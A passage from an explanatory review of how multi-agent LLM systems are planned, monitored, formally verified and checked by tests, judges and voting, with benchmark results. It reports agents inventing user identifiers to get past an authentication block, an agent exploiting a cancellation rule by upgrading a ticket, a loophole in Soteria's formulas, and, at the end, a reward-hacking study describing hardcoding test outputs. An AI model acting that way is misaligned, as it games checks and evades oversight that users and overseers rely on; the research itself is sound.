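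The plan matters because an agent that is blocked without being given an alternative may look for a way around the rule. Dantas and colleagues report on a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Many made up user identifiers to get past authentication, then kept making attempts that were blocked. The study used two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures. With Soteria, a blocked agent can find a permitted next step in the plan.

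Some rules also can't be enforced by a monitor that blocks actions. For example, a rule may require the agent to read a file back after writing it. Writing the file doesn't break the rule, so the monitor has nothing to block. Soteria can require every successful path in the plan to include the later read, and it checks again when the task ends. But if the agent has ignored the plan, that last check can only report the missing read.

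### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three existing runtime guardrails on 207 tasks, using four models. With Soteria, 100% of runs obeyed all the specifications. No baseline exceeded 93% with any model on any of the three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule, with the best baseline for each model first and Soteria second.

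| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The 100% figure is based on violations of the same 98 formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should score close to 100% by construction. The success rates are more informative, since an agent could avoid every violation by doing nothing. On Toolathlon, which consists of long tasks with files and documents, most runs still failed.

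The monitor also prevented more rule violations than the proofs did. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with an unverified plan broke rules 13 times. Verifying the plans reduced this to 10, and adding sub-plans brought it to 12. Adding the monitor reduced it to zero and raised the success rate from 50% to 60%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding counts were 27, 24, 22 and zero. Apparently the agents often departed from correct plans.

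It is less clear how much a verified plan adds to a good monitor. In a repeat of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, He and colleagues ran each system five times and allowed Soteria three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a monitor without a verified plan, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also costs more than the unguarded agent in conversations, because it writes a new plan at every turn. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents with the unguarded agent. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria was cheaper.

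One of the baseline runs shows why the hand-written specifications need checking. Business-class customers may cancel at any time, so an unguarded agent upgraded a customer to business class and then cancelled the reservation. The benchmark gave the run full marks. Soteria's monitor would have stopped it because the agent never checked the flown status. But the two cancellation formulas only check whether an earlier lookup showed a business-class ticket, so an agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and then checked the flown status would satisfy both.

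### Formal models written by a language model

Soteria checks the plan in the language the model wrote it in. Other systems start from a plan in English or from existing code, and a language model has to produce the formal version.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used a model checker, NuSMV, to test whether plans written in English reached their goals. An LLM first translated each plan, turning facts into true-or-false variables and actions into steps with conditions and effects, and writing the goal as "eventually, these facts are true". With GPT-5 as the translator, this method correctly classified 95.89% of plans as valid or invalid, excluding the 6.87% for which GPT-5 wrote unusable formal code. This was slightly worse than simply asking GPT-5 whether each plan was valid, which gave the right answer 99.59% of the time. NuSMV's checks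 were sound, but the translations it checked sometimes didn't match the plans.

An imperfect translation can still be very useful for finding bugs. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team at Anthropic, asked the model Opus 5.5 to formalise parts of the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The model used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that a couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events).

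This is good evidence that formalisation finds faults in orchestration software. A developer can confirm each reported bug in the real code, so a mistake in the translation causes only a false alarm. Proofs that the SDK is free of some kind of bug would be harder to rely on. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a model translating code may drop an error path without affecting the proof, a problem discussed in a later section. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that someone must think of a property before any tool can verify it.

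TLA+'s usual checker, TLC, also explores only systems of a fixed size. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with computers that vote for a leader. Three computers have 38 possible states, and nine have more than a million. A result for three doesn't establish anything about ten. The paper also shows why it matters which property is checked. In one version of its model, a typing error prevents anything from happening, but the rule "there are never two leaders" still passes.

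### Agents that share data

Race conditions are a particular risk when several agents use the same memory, because a model may take seconds or minutes to respond. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th, even though every component worked correctly.

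Khan calls this a stale generation and defines three related errors in TLA+. An agent may plan to use a tool that becomes unavailable before the agent acts, it may build on a result that another agent later withdraws, or actions such as emails and payments may take effect in the wrong order. TLC produced an example of each with two agents and at most four operations.

The two standard ways to prevent stale generations are to lock the data while an agent is using it, and to let the agent work and then check whether anything it read has changed. If something has, the system discards the answer and the agent starts again. In Khan's experiments, locking multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking afterwards added about 8% to token use on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Without protection, stale generations occurred in 1%,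 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads that Khan designed to produce a wide range of rates.

Beyond the TLA+ models, Khan used Verus, a verifier for Rust, to prove that the detection code reports an error exactly when the TLA+ definition applies, and that the running systems prevent stale generations. The guarantee is only conditional for one widely used setting, which skips the final check for agents that read data without writing any. In one workload, 3% of sessions with this setting still had the error. Khan also reproduced a bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another, and proved that a fix works.

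Unlike the eight-state example, these results don't hold for arbitrary model behaviour, because Khan's definitions assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input. That assumption holds for systems that record model outputs and replay them after a failure. For ordinary use, where outputs vary, Khan treats the detector as a screening tool that may miss errors.

### What additional agents cost

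Each additional agent multiplies the number of situations to check. One copy of the eight-state orchestrator running alone has eight, but ten copies that run at once and can affect one another have 8¹⁰, or about a billion, because each copy can be in any of its states while the others are in any of theirs.

According to the August 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues, the time needed to check standard temporal properties of a single agent grows polynomially with the size of the model. When several agents run concurrently, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete in the size of their programs, and no efficient general method is known for problems that hard. Questions about strategy, such as whether two agents could together force a payment through whatever the others do, are harder still. If agents can't observe one another's internal state but remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can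 answer every question of this kind. The survey considers this the realistic case for language models.

These are worst-case results, and many practical systems will be easier to check, but the evidence so far is limited. The survey reports that temporal logic has been used to check single-agent plans of 5 to 30 actions. The two multi-agent studies in its main sample both merged all the agents into a single state machine, which avoids the hard part of the problem. The contracts described in the previous section are a more promising way to limit the computation, but they help only if the planner can divide the work so that agents depend on each other in a few clearly stated ways.

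### A correct workflow can deliver wrong code

The proof for the eight-state orchestrator treats the verdict "pass" as an arbitrary choice, so it would still hold if the check were a coin toss. Likewise, a coding agent under Soteria could run the tests before every merge, as its policy requires, and still merge faulty code that the tests miss.

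## Checks short of proof: tests, model judges and voting

An orchestrator can estimate how likely the finished program is to be right even when nobody has proved its parts correct. If a request splits into n parts, and an agent gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, then all n parts are right with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each part right 70% of the time would get all 20 parts of a job right less than once in a thousand runs, since 0.7²⁰ is about 0.0008.

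A check improves these odds by an amount that depends on two error rates. Let a be the chance that it accepts a part that is wrong, and b the chance that it rejects a part that is right. The orchestrator asks for new attempts until the check accepts one. An attempt can pass because the agent did the part correctly and the check agreed, which has probability p(1 − b), or because the agent made a mistake and the check missed it, which has probability (1 − p)a. The chance that an accepted part is right is therefore

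$$r = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

and the whole job is right with probability rⁿ.

With p = 0.7, b = 0.05 and n = 20, a check that accepts 10% of wrong parts gives an r of about 0.957, and the whole job is right about 41% of the time. If the check accepts only 1% of wrong parts, r is about 0.9955 and the whole job is right about 91% of the time. Wrong rejections do less harm. With a at 0.01, raising b from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the chance that the whole job is right from 91% to 84% and raises the average number of attempts per part from 1.5 to 2.8. For a sound proof checker, a is zero with respect to the contract, so r is 1 even if the agent usually fails.

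Few developers know the value of a for their own checks. They can estimate it by planting faults in correct code and counting how many the check misses, but an agent's real mistakes may be subtler than the planted ones.

### When errors are correlated

The formula optimistically assumes that all attempts and verdicts are independent. Two checks that each accept 10% of wrong parts would together accept 1% if their errors were independent, and the 20-part job would again be right about 91% of the time. If both checks accept the same wrong parts, the second adds nothing and the figure stays near 41%.

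Retries cause a similar problem. If an agent always gets a part wrong, every new attempt is another chance for the fault to pass the check. Over three attempts, a false-acceptance rate of 10% becomes 27%. The rate can rise further if the agent learns to satisfy the check without doing the job, which the next section covers.

Correlation between the parts can help. If all 20 parts succeed or fail together, the job succeeds 70% of the time even without a check. But the failures are harder to notice, because parts based on the same misreading will fit together well.

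### What a passed test establishes

Tests can put an upper bound on a program's failure rate, but only for inputs like the ones tested. A program that fails on 1% of the inputs from a random generator would pass 300 tests drawn from that generator with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 passes without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally, N passes without a failure support a rate below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

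Suppose the `scan` function from the bookings example wrongly reports a clash when one meeting ends exactly as the next begins. If the generator picks times at random to the second, two bookings will almost never touch. The function will probably pass all 300 tests, even though it would be wrong every day in an office with back-to-back meetings.

### VeriMAP: a planner that writes the checks

In VeriMAP, the system from the first section, the planner writes checks called verification functions. Each is either a short Python program that tests the output or a plain English instruction for a model judge. For `sort`, a Python function could test that start times never decrease and that the output has the same entries as the input. For a part that writes an error message, the instruction might be to confirm that the message names both bookings. On hard programming tasks, the planner wrote mostly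 Python checks, about 14 per task, while on questions about news articles it wrote almost all its checks in English.

Xu and colleagues show the difference this can make with a problem from a mathematics competition. It asks for a number x that is never a solution of this equation, whatever the value of a:

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

The agent answered 2 and −2. Setting x = 2 gives 16 = 0, which is false for every a, so 2 is correct. Setting x = −2 gives 0 = 0, so −2 is always a solution and the agent was wrong to include it. A general-purpose model judge followed the agent's reasoning and approved both numbers. VeriMAP's planner had written a Python check that substituted each candidate into the original equation. The check rejected −2, and the agent corrected its answer on the next attempt.

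Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on five benchmarks: MultiHopRAG (questions that draw on several news articles), HumanEval (short Python functions), BigCodeBench-Hard (74 harder programming tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Olympiads (competition mathematics). GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini carried them out. The planner had no access to the benchmarks' own tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

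| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Plan without checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Plan with a general model judge | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP without replanning | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |
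| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

Splitting the work without checks did worse than GPT-4.1 alone on all five benchmarks. VeriMAP did best on all five, but it beat GPT-4.1 alone by only three tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and 0.4 percentage points on Olympiads. It beat the general judge by much more on both.

Much of that lead came from replanning, which added more than nine points to VeriMAP's score on each of these two benchmarks. With the general judge, replanning added about five points on Olympiads and nothing on BigCodeBench-Hard.

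Results with other planners were mixed. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiads problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. But o3 alone did better on HumanEval, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone scored 84.4% on MultiHopRAG, compared with 64.6% when it planned for VeriMAP. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already does a task very well, planning it well may be harder than doing it.

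The general judge was so little help on hard code because it accepted every wrong program, even though it had tools for running code. It wrongly accepted programs on 71.6% of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, which is exactly the share of tasks that its system got wrong. In the formula above, a check with a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the chance of success at p. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would presumably reject programs more often.

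VeriMAP's own checks were stricter but still unreliable. On the same benchmark, Xu and colleagues report a wrong-acceptance rate of 23.0% and a wrong-rejection rate of 21.6%. If these are also shares of all 74 tasks, as seems likely from the numbers, the checks accepted 31 final programs, of which 14 were right, and rejected another 16 that were right. Accepted programs would then have been right 45% of the time, only slightly above the 41% for all programs. The checks seem to have helped more by prompting new attempts than by identifying correct programs.

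Requiring a program to pass every check makes it more likely that a correct program is rejected. If 14 independent checks each reject 5% of correct programs, about half of all correct programs will fail at least one check.

VeriMAP's checks also aren't independent of the plan, because the same model writes both. If the planner wrongly treats back-to-back meetings as a clash, it will ask for a program that does the same and write tests that the faulty program passes. A test suite written before the request doesn't have this weakness, which matters for the large builds described in a later section.

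### When "verified" means that a model approved

Other orchestrators rely on a model judge throughout. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), a model reads each agent's response and decides whether to continue, retry with a clearer message, or interrupt the work and change the plan.

*Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes VMAO, a system that answers market research questions, such as what is driving a change in revenue per customer. It splits the question into a graph of smaller ones, and agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 research them. Claude Opus 4.5 then judges whether each answer is complete and properly sourced. If Opus finds gaps, VMAO repeats some of the research or adds new questions.

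"Verified" here means that a model considered the answer complete, and the final report may not meet even that standard. VMAO normally aims for complete answers to 80% of the smaller questions, but it also stops when progress slows, after three rounds, or after using a million tokens. More than 75% of the test queries ended for one of these last three reasons.

On 25 queries, VMAO scored 4.2 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 3.1 for a single agent and 3.5 for a fixed sequence of agents without a judge. It used 8.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. Opus 4.5 also gave the initial scores, and human experts changed fewer than 15% of them. VMAO is likely to score well with Opus because it revises its work in response to Opus's criticisms, so the gain is probably smaller than it looks.

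Zhang and colleagues chose to measure completeness because open-ended research questions have no single right answer. They acknowledge that their judge can confirm that a claim has a source, but not that it is true. This limitation is more serious for code, because a program can have every requested feature and still compute the wrong result.

A separate judge is better placed to check an agent's work than the agent itself. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes self-review as fast but blind to the agent's own mistakes. The judge's advantage depends on whether it tends to miss different mistakes than the agent does.

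### MAKER: a million steps by vote

Voting can improve reliability without any check on the answers. The orchestrator gives the same task to several agents and takes the most common answer. This assumes that correct answers will agree and mistakes will differ.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, used a separate agent for each move and gave each agent only the strategy, the previous move and the current position.

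MAKER keeps collecting answers for a move until one is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all mistakes are the same wrong answer, which receives each vote with probability 1 − p. Any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins has a mirror image, with every vote swapped, in which the right answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the mirror image is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. Those are the odds that the right answer wins, which gives

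$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

If agents are right 99% of the time and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves. A run of a million moves then succeeds about 34% of the time. With k = 4, it succeeds about 99% of the time, and without voting it practically never does.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks remain affordable. Giving each agent more steps is expensive, because two votes count as the same only if their whole sequences match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with p = 0.99 and the same k, giving each agent 100 steps instead of one multiplies the total cost by about 2.7, and giving it 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

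In the actual run, GPT-4.1-mini made every move correctly with k = 3. Cognizant (2025), the company behind MAKER, said that small models like this one offered the best reliability for the money. MAKER discarded badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens because they were wrong more often and because discarding them reduced the number of moves on which several agents failed together.

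Some correlated errors remained, and one move took 18 votes to settle. In two sample wrong answers for that move, the agents read a stack from the wrong end and chose the same illegal move, but they described the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted their votes separately.

MAKER did not have to work out how to split the task, because Meyerson and colleagues defined a step as one move and put a complete strategy in every prompt: move the smallest disc to the next peg on every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. They acknowledge that a short program could do the same, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan reliably, separately from whether they can devise one. In a small experiment on multiplication, agents also proposed ways to split the problem and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, this version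 solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

### The Six Sigma Agent

MAKER requires answers to match exactly, but in office work, such as checking invoices, "$5M" and "5 million" should count as the same answer. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply voting to this kind of work. Their system collects five answers from a mix of cheap models and groups them by similarity of meaning. If at least 60% fall into one group, a model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise, the system collects four more answers at a time, up to a total of 13. Patel and colleagues put the cost at 80% below that of a single expensive model.

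If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, independently, most of the five will be wrong in about 0.12% of cases. The paper's much stronger main claim is that, with up to 13 votes, the system makes 3.4 errors per million actions, a standard known in manufacturing as "six sigma". An appendix derives this figure from a probability formula, and the paper doesn't give the number of tasks tested. By the 3/N rule, supporting the figure would take almost 900,000 tasks without an error.

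The voting rule doesn't achieve that rate either, even if errors are independent. By the same formula, at least four of the first five answers are wrong about 30 times in a million. If the wrong answers agree, as the formula assumes, the system accepts their result without collecting any more answers.

Correlation raises the error rate much further. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of models from different companies. At that correlation, their formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, and adding more voters hardly lowers that limit.

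### Voting on code

Programs are harder to vote on because two correct ones rarely have the same text. One agent may write `sort` as an insertion sort and another as a merge sort, and exact matching would count these as competing answers. Grouping by similarity can put correct and incorrect programs together. A correct `scan` tests whether the next booking starts before the current one ends. Changing "<" to "≤" makes it wrong about every pair of back-to-back meetings, but the two versions would almost certainly be in the same group.

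It makes more sense to run the candidates on the same inputs and vote on their outputs. Meyerson and colleagues say coding systems often do this with complete programs. Voting suits `scan`, whose answer is always "clash" or "no clash". It suits `sort` less well, because the contract allows bookings with the same start time in either order, so two correct programs can disagree. Checking each output against the contract avoids this problem, and the orchestrator then needs only one correct candidate instead of a majority.

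Voting also lowers accuracy when most agents are wrong in the same way. If p is 0.4 and all the wrong programs behave alike, requiring a three-vote lead selects a correct program only 23% of the time. Wrong programs often differ from one another, which splits their votes, but agents that misread a request in the same way will agree on a wrong answer.

Even when voting works, a good check can need far fewer attempts. In the 20-part job with p = 0.7, requiring a six-vote lead gives an 88% chance that every part is right and takes about 15 attempts per part. The check that accepts 1% of wrong parts gave a 91% chance with 1.5 attempts per part.

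Disagreement between candidates can still be informative. In one of Patel and colleagues' cases, the models split three to two over how serious a security report was, and the split prompted a human review. If five versions of the clash reporter give the same results except on back-to-back meetings, the orchestrator can ask the user how to treat those.

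## Experiments on dividing coding work among agents

Retries and votes do little to help when parts pass their own checks but don't fit together. Contracts can prevent many of these mismatches, and several experiments show what happens without them.

### The Specification Gap

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) varied how much two agents knew about a program they were writing together. The tasks were 51 Python classes from an existing benchmark. A class groups data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. Each agent wrote about half of the methods without communicating with the other, and a script joined the results. For comparison, a single agent wrote each class alone. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

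Each task came in four versions. The fullest version described every method, named the data structures to use and gave examples. The table shows the average percentage of tests that the finished classes passed.

| What the agents received | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6 | 58.2 |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8 | 43.0 |
| Short descriptions that name no data structures | 66.0 | 36.5 |
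| Only the names and parameters of the methods | 55.8 | 24.6 |

Removing all the detail lowered the scores of one agent and two agents by about the same amount, roughly 33 percentage points. Two agents scored about 30 points lower than one at every level of detail, including the highest.

One of the classes keeps student records. Working only from names and parameters, one agent stored the scores in a list and the other used a dictionary, which finds each entry by a key, here the student and the course. Their methods crashed when run together, and the combined class passed none of its 31 tests. A single agent with the full description wrote a class that passed 30.

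A second experiment, on 53 tasks, tested whether a third agent could repair such classes. Two agents again worked from names and parameters only, and the third then merged their code. When the third agent also had only the names and parameters, the merged code passed 52.7% of the tests. When it had the full specification, the merged code passed 88.9%, about the same as code written by a single agent with the full specification (88.3%).

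Some merging agents also received a report from a program that compared the two halves and listed conflicts, such as a list in one and a dictionary in the other. When the agents had only names and parameters, the report made no difference to the average pass rate. When they had the full specification, the pass rate was lower with the report (82.3%) than without it. The report shows that the halves disagree, but not which of them the tests expect. On the student records, a merging agent with only the names and parameters passed 14 tests without the report and 2 with it.

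Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to recover from a failed split. But the merging agent may have just rewritten the class. It had everything a single agent needs to do the whole job and did as well as one, so the first two agents' work may have added to the cost without improving the result.

### How much of the gap the design created

The size of the gap is partly due to the experiment's design. Chacón Sartori told one of the two agents always to store data in lists and the other always to use dictionaries. The single agent could see the constructor, the method that sets up the class's data, but the two agents could not, and it would have shown them which structure to use.

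A follow-up on 50 tasks tested the effect of hiding the constructor. Averaged over the four levels of detail, a single agent that could see it passed 72.3% of the tests. Two agents passed 41.2% without it and 56.6% with it, so showing it to them closed about half the gap. Chacón Sartori takes the remaining 15.7 points as evidence that the opposing instructions don't cause the gap, but the follow-up can't show that because the two agents still had those instructions. They also ran at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random. In a repeat of the main experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, the gaps were 25.5 to 38.8 points, but the design was the same.

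Removing the names of the data structures lowered the score by 6.5 points for two agents and 11.8 for a single agent. If naming the structures were what keeps agents compatible, two agents should have lost more, so the results also don't quite support that idea. Removing the examples did hurt two agents more, by 15.2 points compared with 10.8. The examples showed actual data, such as a student's entry with its fields and values, which may leave less unclear than the word "dictionary" does.

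### Two agents in one codebase

Other experiments leave out the conflicting instructions. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task asks for two new features that are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. Two agents took one feature each, worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, they delivered both features in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent that did both.

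The messages reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of edits change the same lines and the merging software can't combine them. They didn't raise the success rate. The agents mostly used the messages to agree on who would edit which lines. In one failed task, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent clearly explained its plan and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In another 32%, an agent failed to do something it had promised.

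On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each agent normally has its own feature to implement, so the larger groups probably also had more work to do.

The penalty has since become much smaller. In May 2026 the project's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5 with different agent software. A single agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and two equal agents on 51%. Two agents succeeded on 61% when they shared a task list and notes, and one of them acted as lead, combining the two features and testing the result. In trials on about 50 tasks, removing the shared notes cut successes from 31 to 15.

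The median task took longer with a lead (4 minutes 23 seconds) than with a single agent (3 minutes 50 seconds), because the lead kept working for about two minutes after the other agent had finished. In 87% of the failures with a lead, the combined code didn't run, so the tests couldn't start. A final build step in ordinary code, which the lead couldn't skip, would at least stop the orchestrator from accepting such work.

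*Relic* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the benchmark's tasks. One agent completed 26 and two ordinary peers completed 13. Two peers that used Relic's coordination system completed 28.

### Parts that pass their own tests

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested pairs of requests that are especially hard to combine. In pairs they call contradictory, both requests change the same code. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants the option of descending order, and both changes affect the same line. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code must agree on an interface, but one agent might write a lookup function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

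The table covers 85 pairs in total and gives the percentage for which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. The last two columns give token use relative to a single agent.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost, contradictory | Cost, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One agent that delegates each request to a subagent | 58 | 77 | 1.58 | 1.18 |
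| Two agents in turn | 54 | 77 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20 | 63 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Two agents at once, with messages and both requests | 56 | 83 | 2.74 | 1.31 |

The second row, delegation, is closest to the pipelines described so far because one agent knows the whole job and hands out the parts. Delegation did far better on contradictory pairs than agents that worked at the same time without a coordinator, but it did no better than one agent working alone and cost more. With six combinations of open models and agent software, delegation averaged 46% on contradictory pairs and 59% on complementary ones, compared with 60% and 72% for a single agent, though it used fewer tokens in most of those combinations.

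Better tests for each part don't solve the problem. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each of two parallel agents the tests for its own request, the agents satisfied both requests in only 38% of contradictory pairs. A single agent given all the tests did so in 98%. Across the parallel arrangements, 58% of failures on contradictory pairs involved two pieces of code that each passed its own tests but could not be combined. Nearly all of those produced a merge conflict, which an orchestrator can detect. Failures on complementary pairs were less visible. In 53% of them, the code merged cleanly but the two halves were inconsistent in a name, a parameter or the shape of the data.

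Agents that work in turn avoid merge conflicts, but the second may undo the first one's work. This happened in 23% of handovers on contradictory pairs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because they treated the other agent's changes as failed attempts at their own task.

Much of the parallel agents' disadvantage came from a lack of information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a criticism by Ao and colleagues that applies to many such studies: if one arrangement gives its agents more information than another, a difference in results may have nothing to do with how the agents divide the work. In the fairer comparison in the table's last row, both parallel agents knew both requests and could send messages. They came within 6 points of the single agent on contradictory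 pairs and 3 on complementary ones, but used 2.74 times as many tokens on the contradictory pairs.

Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs that ordinary merging could not solve, or that needed a shared interface, so their failure rates don't apply to coding work in general. A sensible planner would give one agent both changes to the sorting line.

### When splitting helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing a single agent against four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It used nine models and gave each arrangement a similar total computing budget. On average, teams did about as well as single agents, but they did much better in some cases and much worse in others.

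The gains were largest on financial analysis, where a team with an orchestrator scored 63.1% and a single agent scored 34.9%. One agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations, and none of them needed the others' results until the end. The losses were largest on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent scored 56.8%, and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A team assigned separate agents to the recipe and the inventory, although both were already easy to see, and used part of its budget on messages.

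The gap between teams and single agents was smaller on coding tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, single agents fixed 52.2% and the four kinds of team fixed between 44.4% and 51.1%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, single agents scored 34.4%, agents that worked independently 35.0%, and teams with an orchestrator 27.8%. Both benchmarks used only 20 tasks per arrangement, so small differences mean little.

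Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results and the strongest models they tested date from 2025. Teams and single agents also had equal budgets, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent. That makes the comparison fair, but a developer with a larger budget may see better results from a team.

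Weaker models may gain more from working in a team. The TeamBench leaderboard compares a single agent with a team of a planner, a worker and a checker. As of May 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.2% as a single agent and 28.9% as a team. Claude Opus 4.7 rose only from 35.6% to 37.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 33.3% to 28.9%.

The results favour splitting coding work when the parts touch different code, when someone has settled the interfaces and data formats in advance, and when one agent or program is responsible for the combined result. If two parts need to change the same function, one agent should usually write both. The benchmarks in this section mostly use jobs that a single agent could do, so they can't show how much splitting helps when a job is too large for one agent.

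### What a catalogue of failures can show

Researchers have also studied records of failed runs. The best-known collection is MAST, by Cemri and colleagues. It contains 1,642 annotated traces (records of complete runs) from seven agent frameworks, according to *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026). The models include GPT-4o and CodeLlama, which are old by current standards.

MAST sorts the failures into 14 modes in three groups. The first group covers flaws in system design, such as vague specifications and unclear roles. The second covers misalignment between agents, including lost information and conflicting goals, and the third covers missing or inadequate checks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than model limits.

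That figure is consistent with the experiments, but it is observational. Labelling a failed run "vague specification" doesn't establish that a clearer specification would have saved it, or that a single agent would have succeeded. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, show why failed runs should be compared with successful ones. They studied debates among several agents and found at least one error in 91.2% of those that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of failures compared with 8% of successes. A developer who looked only at failures might spend effort on the reasoning errors.

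### How cheating spreads

The agents in these experiments were trying to do the job, but an agent may also satisfy a check without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how this behaviour passes from one agent to another. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the designs and predictions before running them.

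The agents received programming problems with tests they could run. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to change the tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Suppose a test for the bookings program wrongly expects "clash" for [9,10) and [10,11). An agent could cheat by adding a line that returns "clash" for exactly those two bookings. An honest agent would instead submit a correct program that fails the test, or report that the test is wrong.

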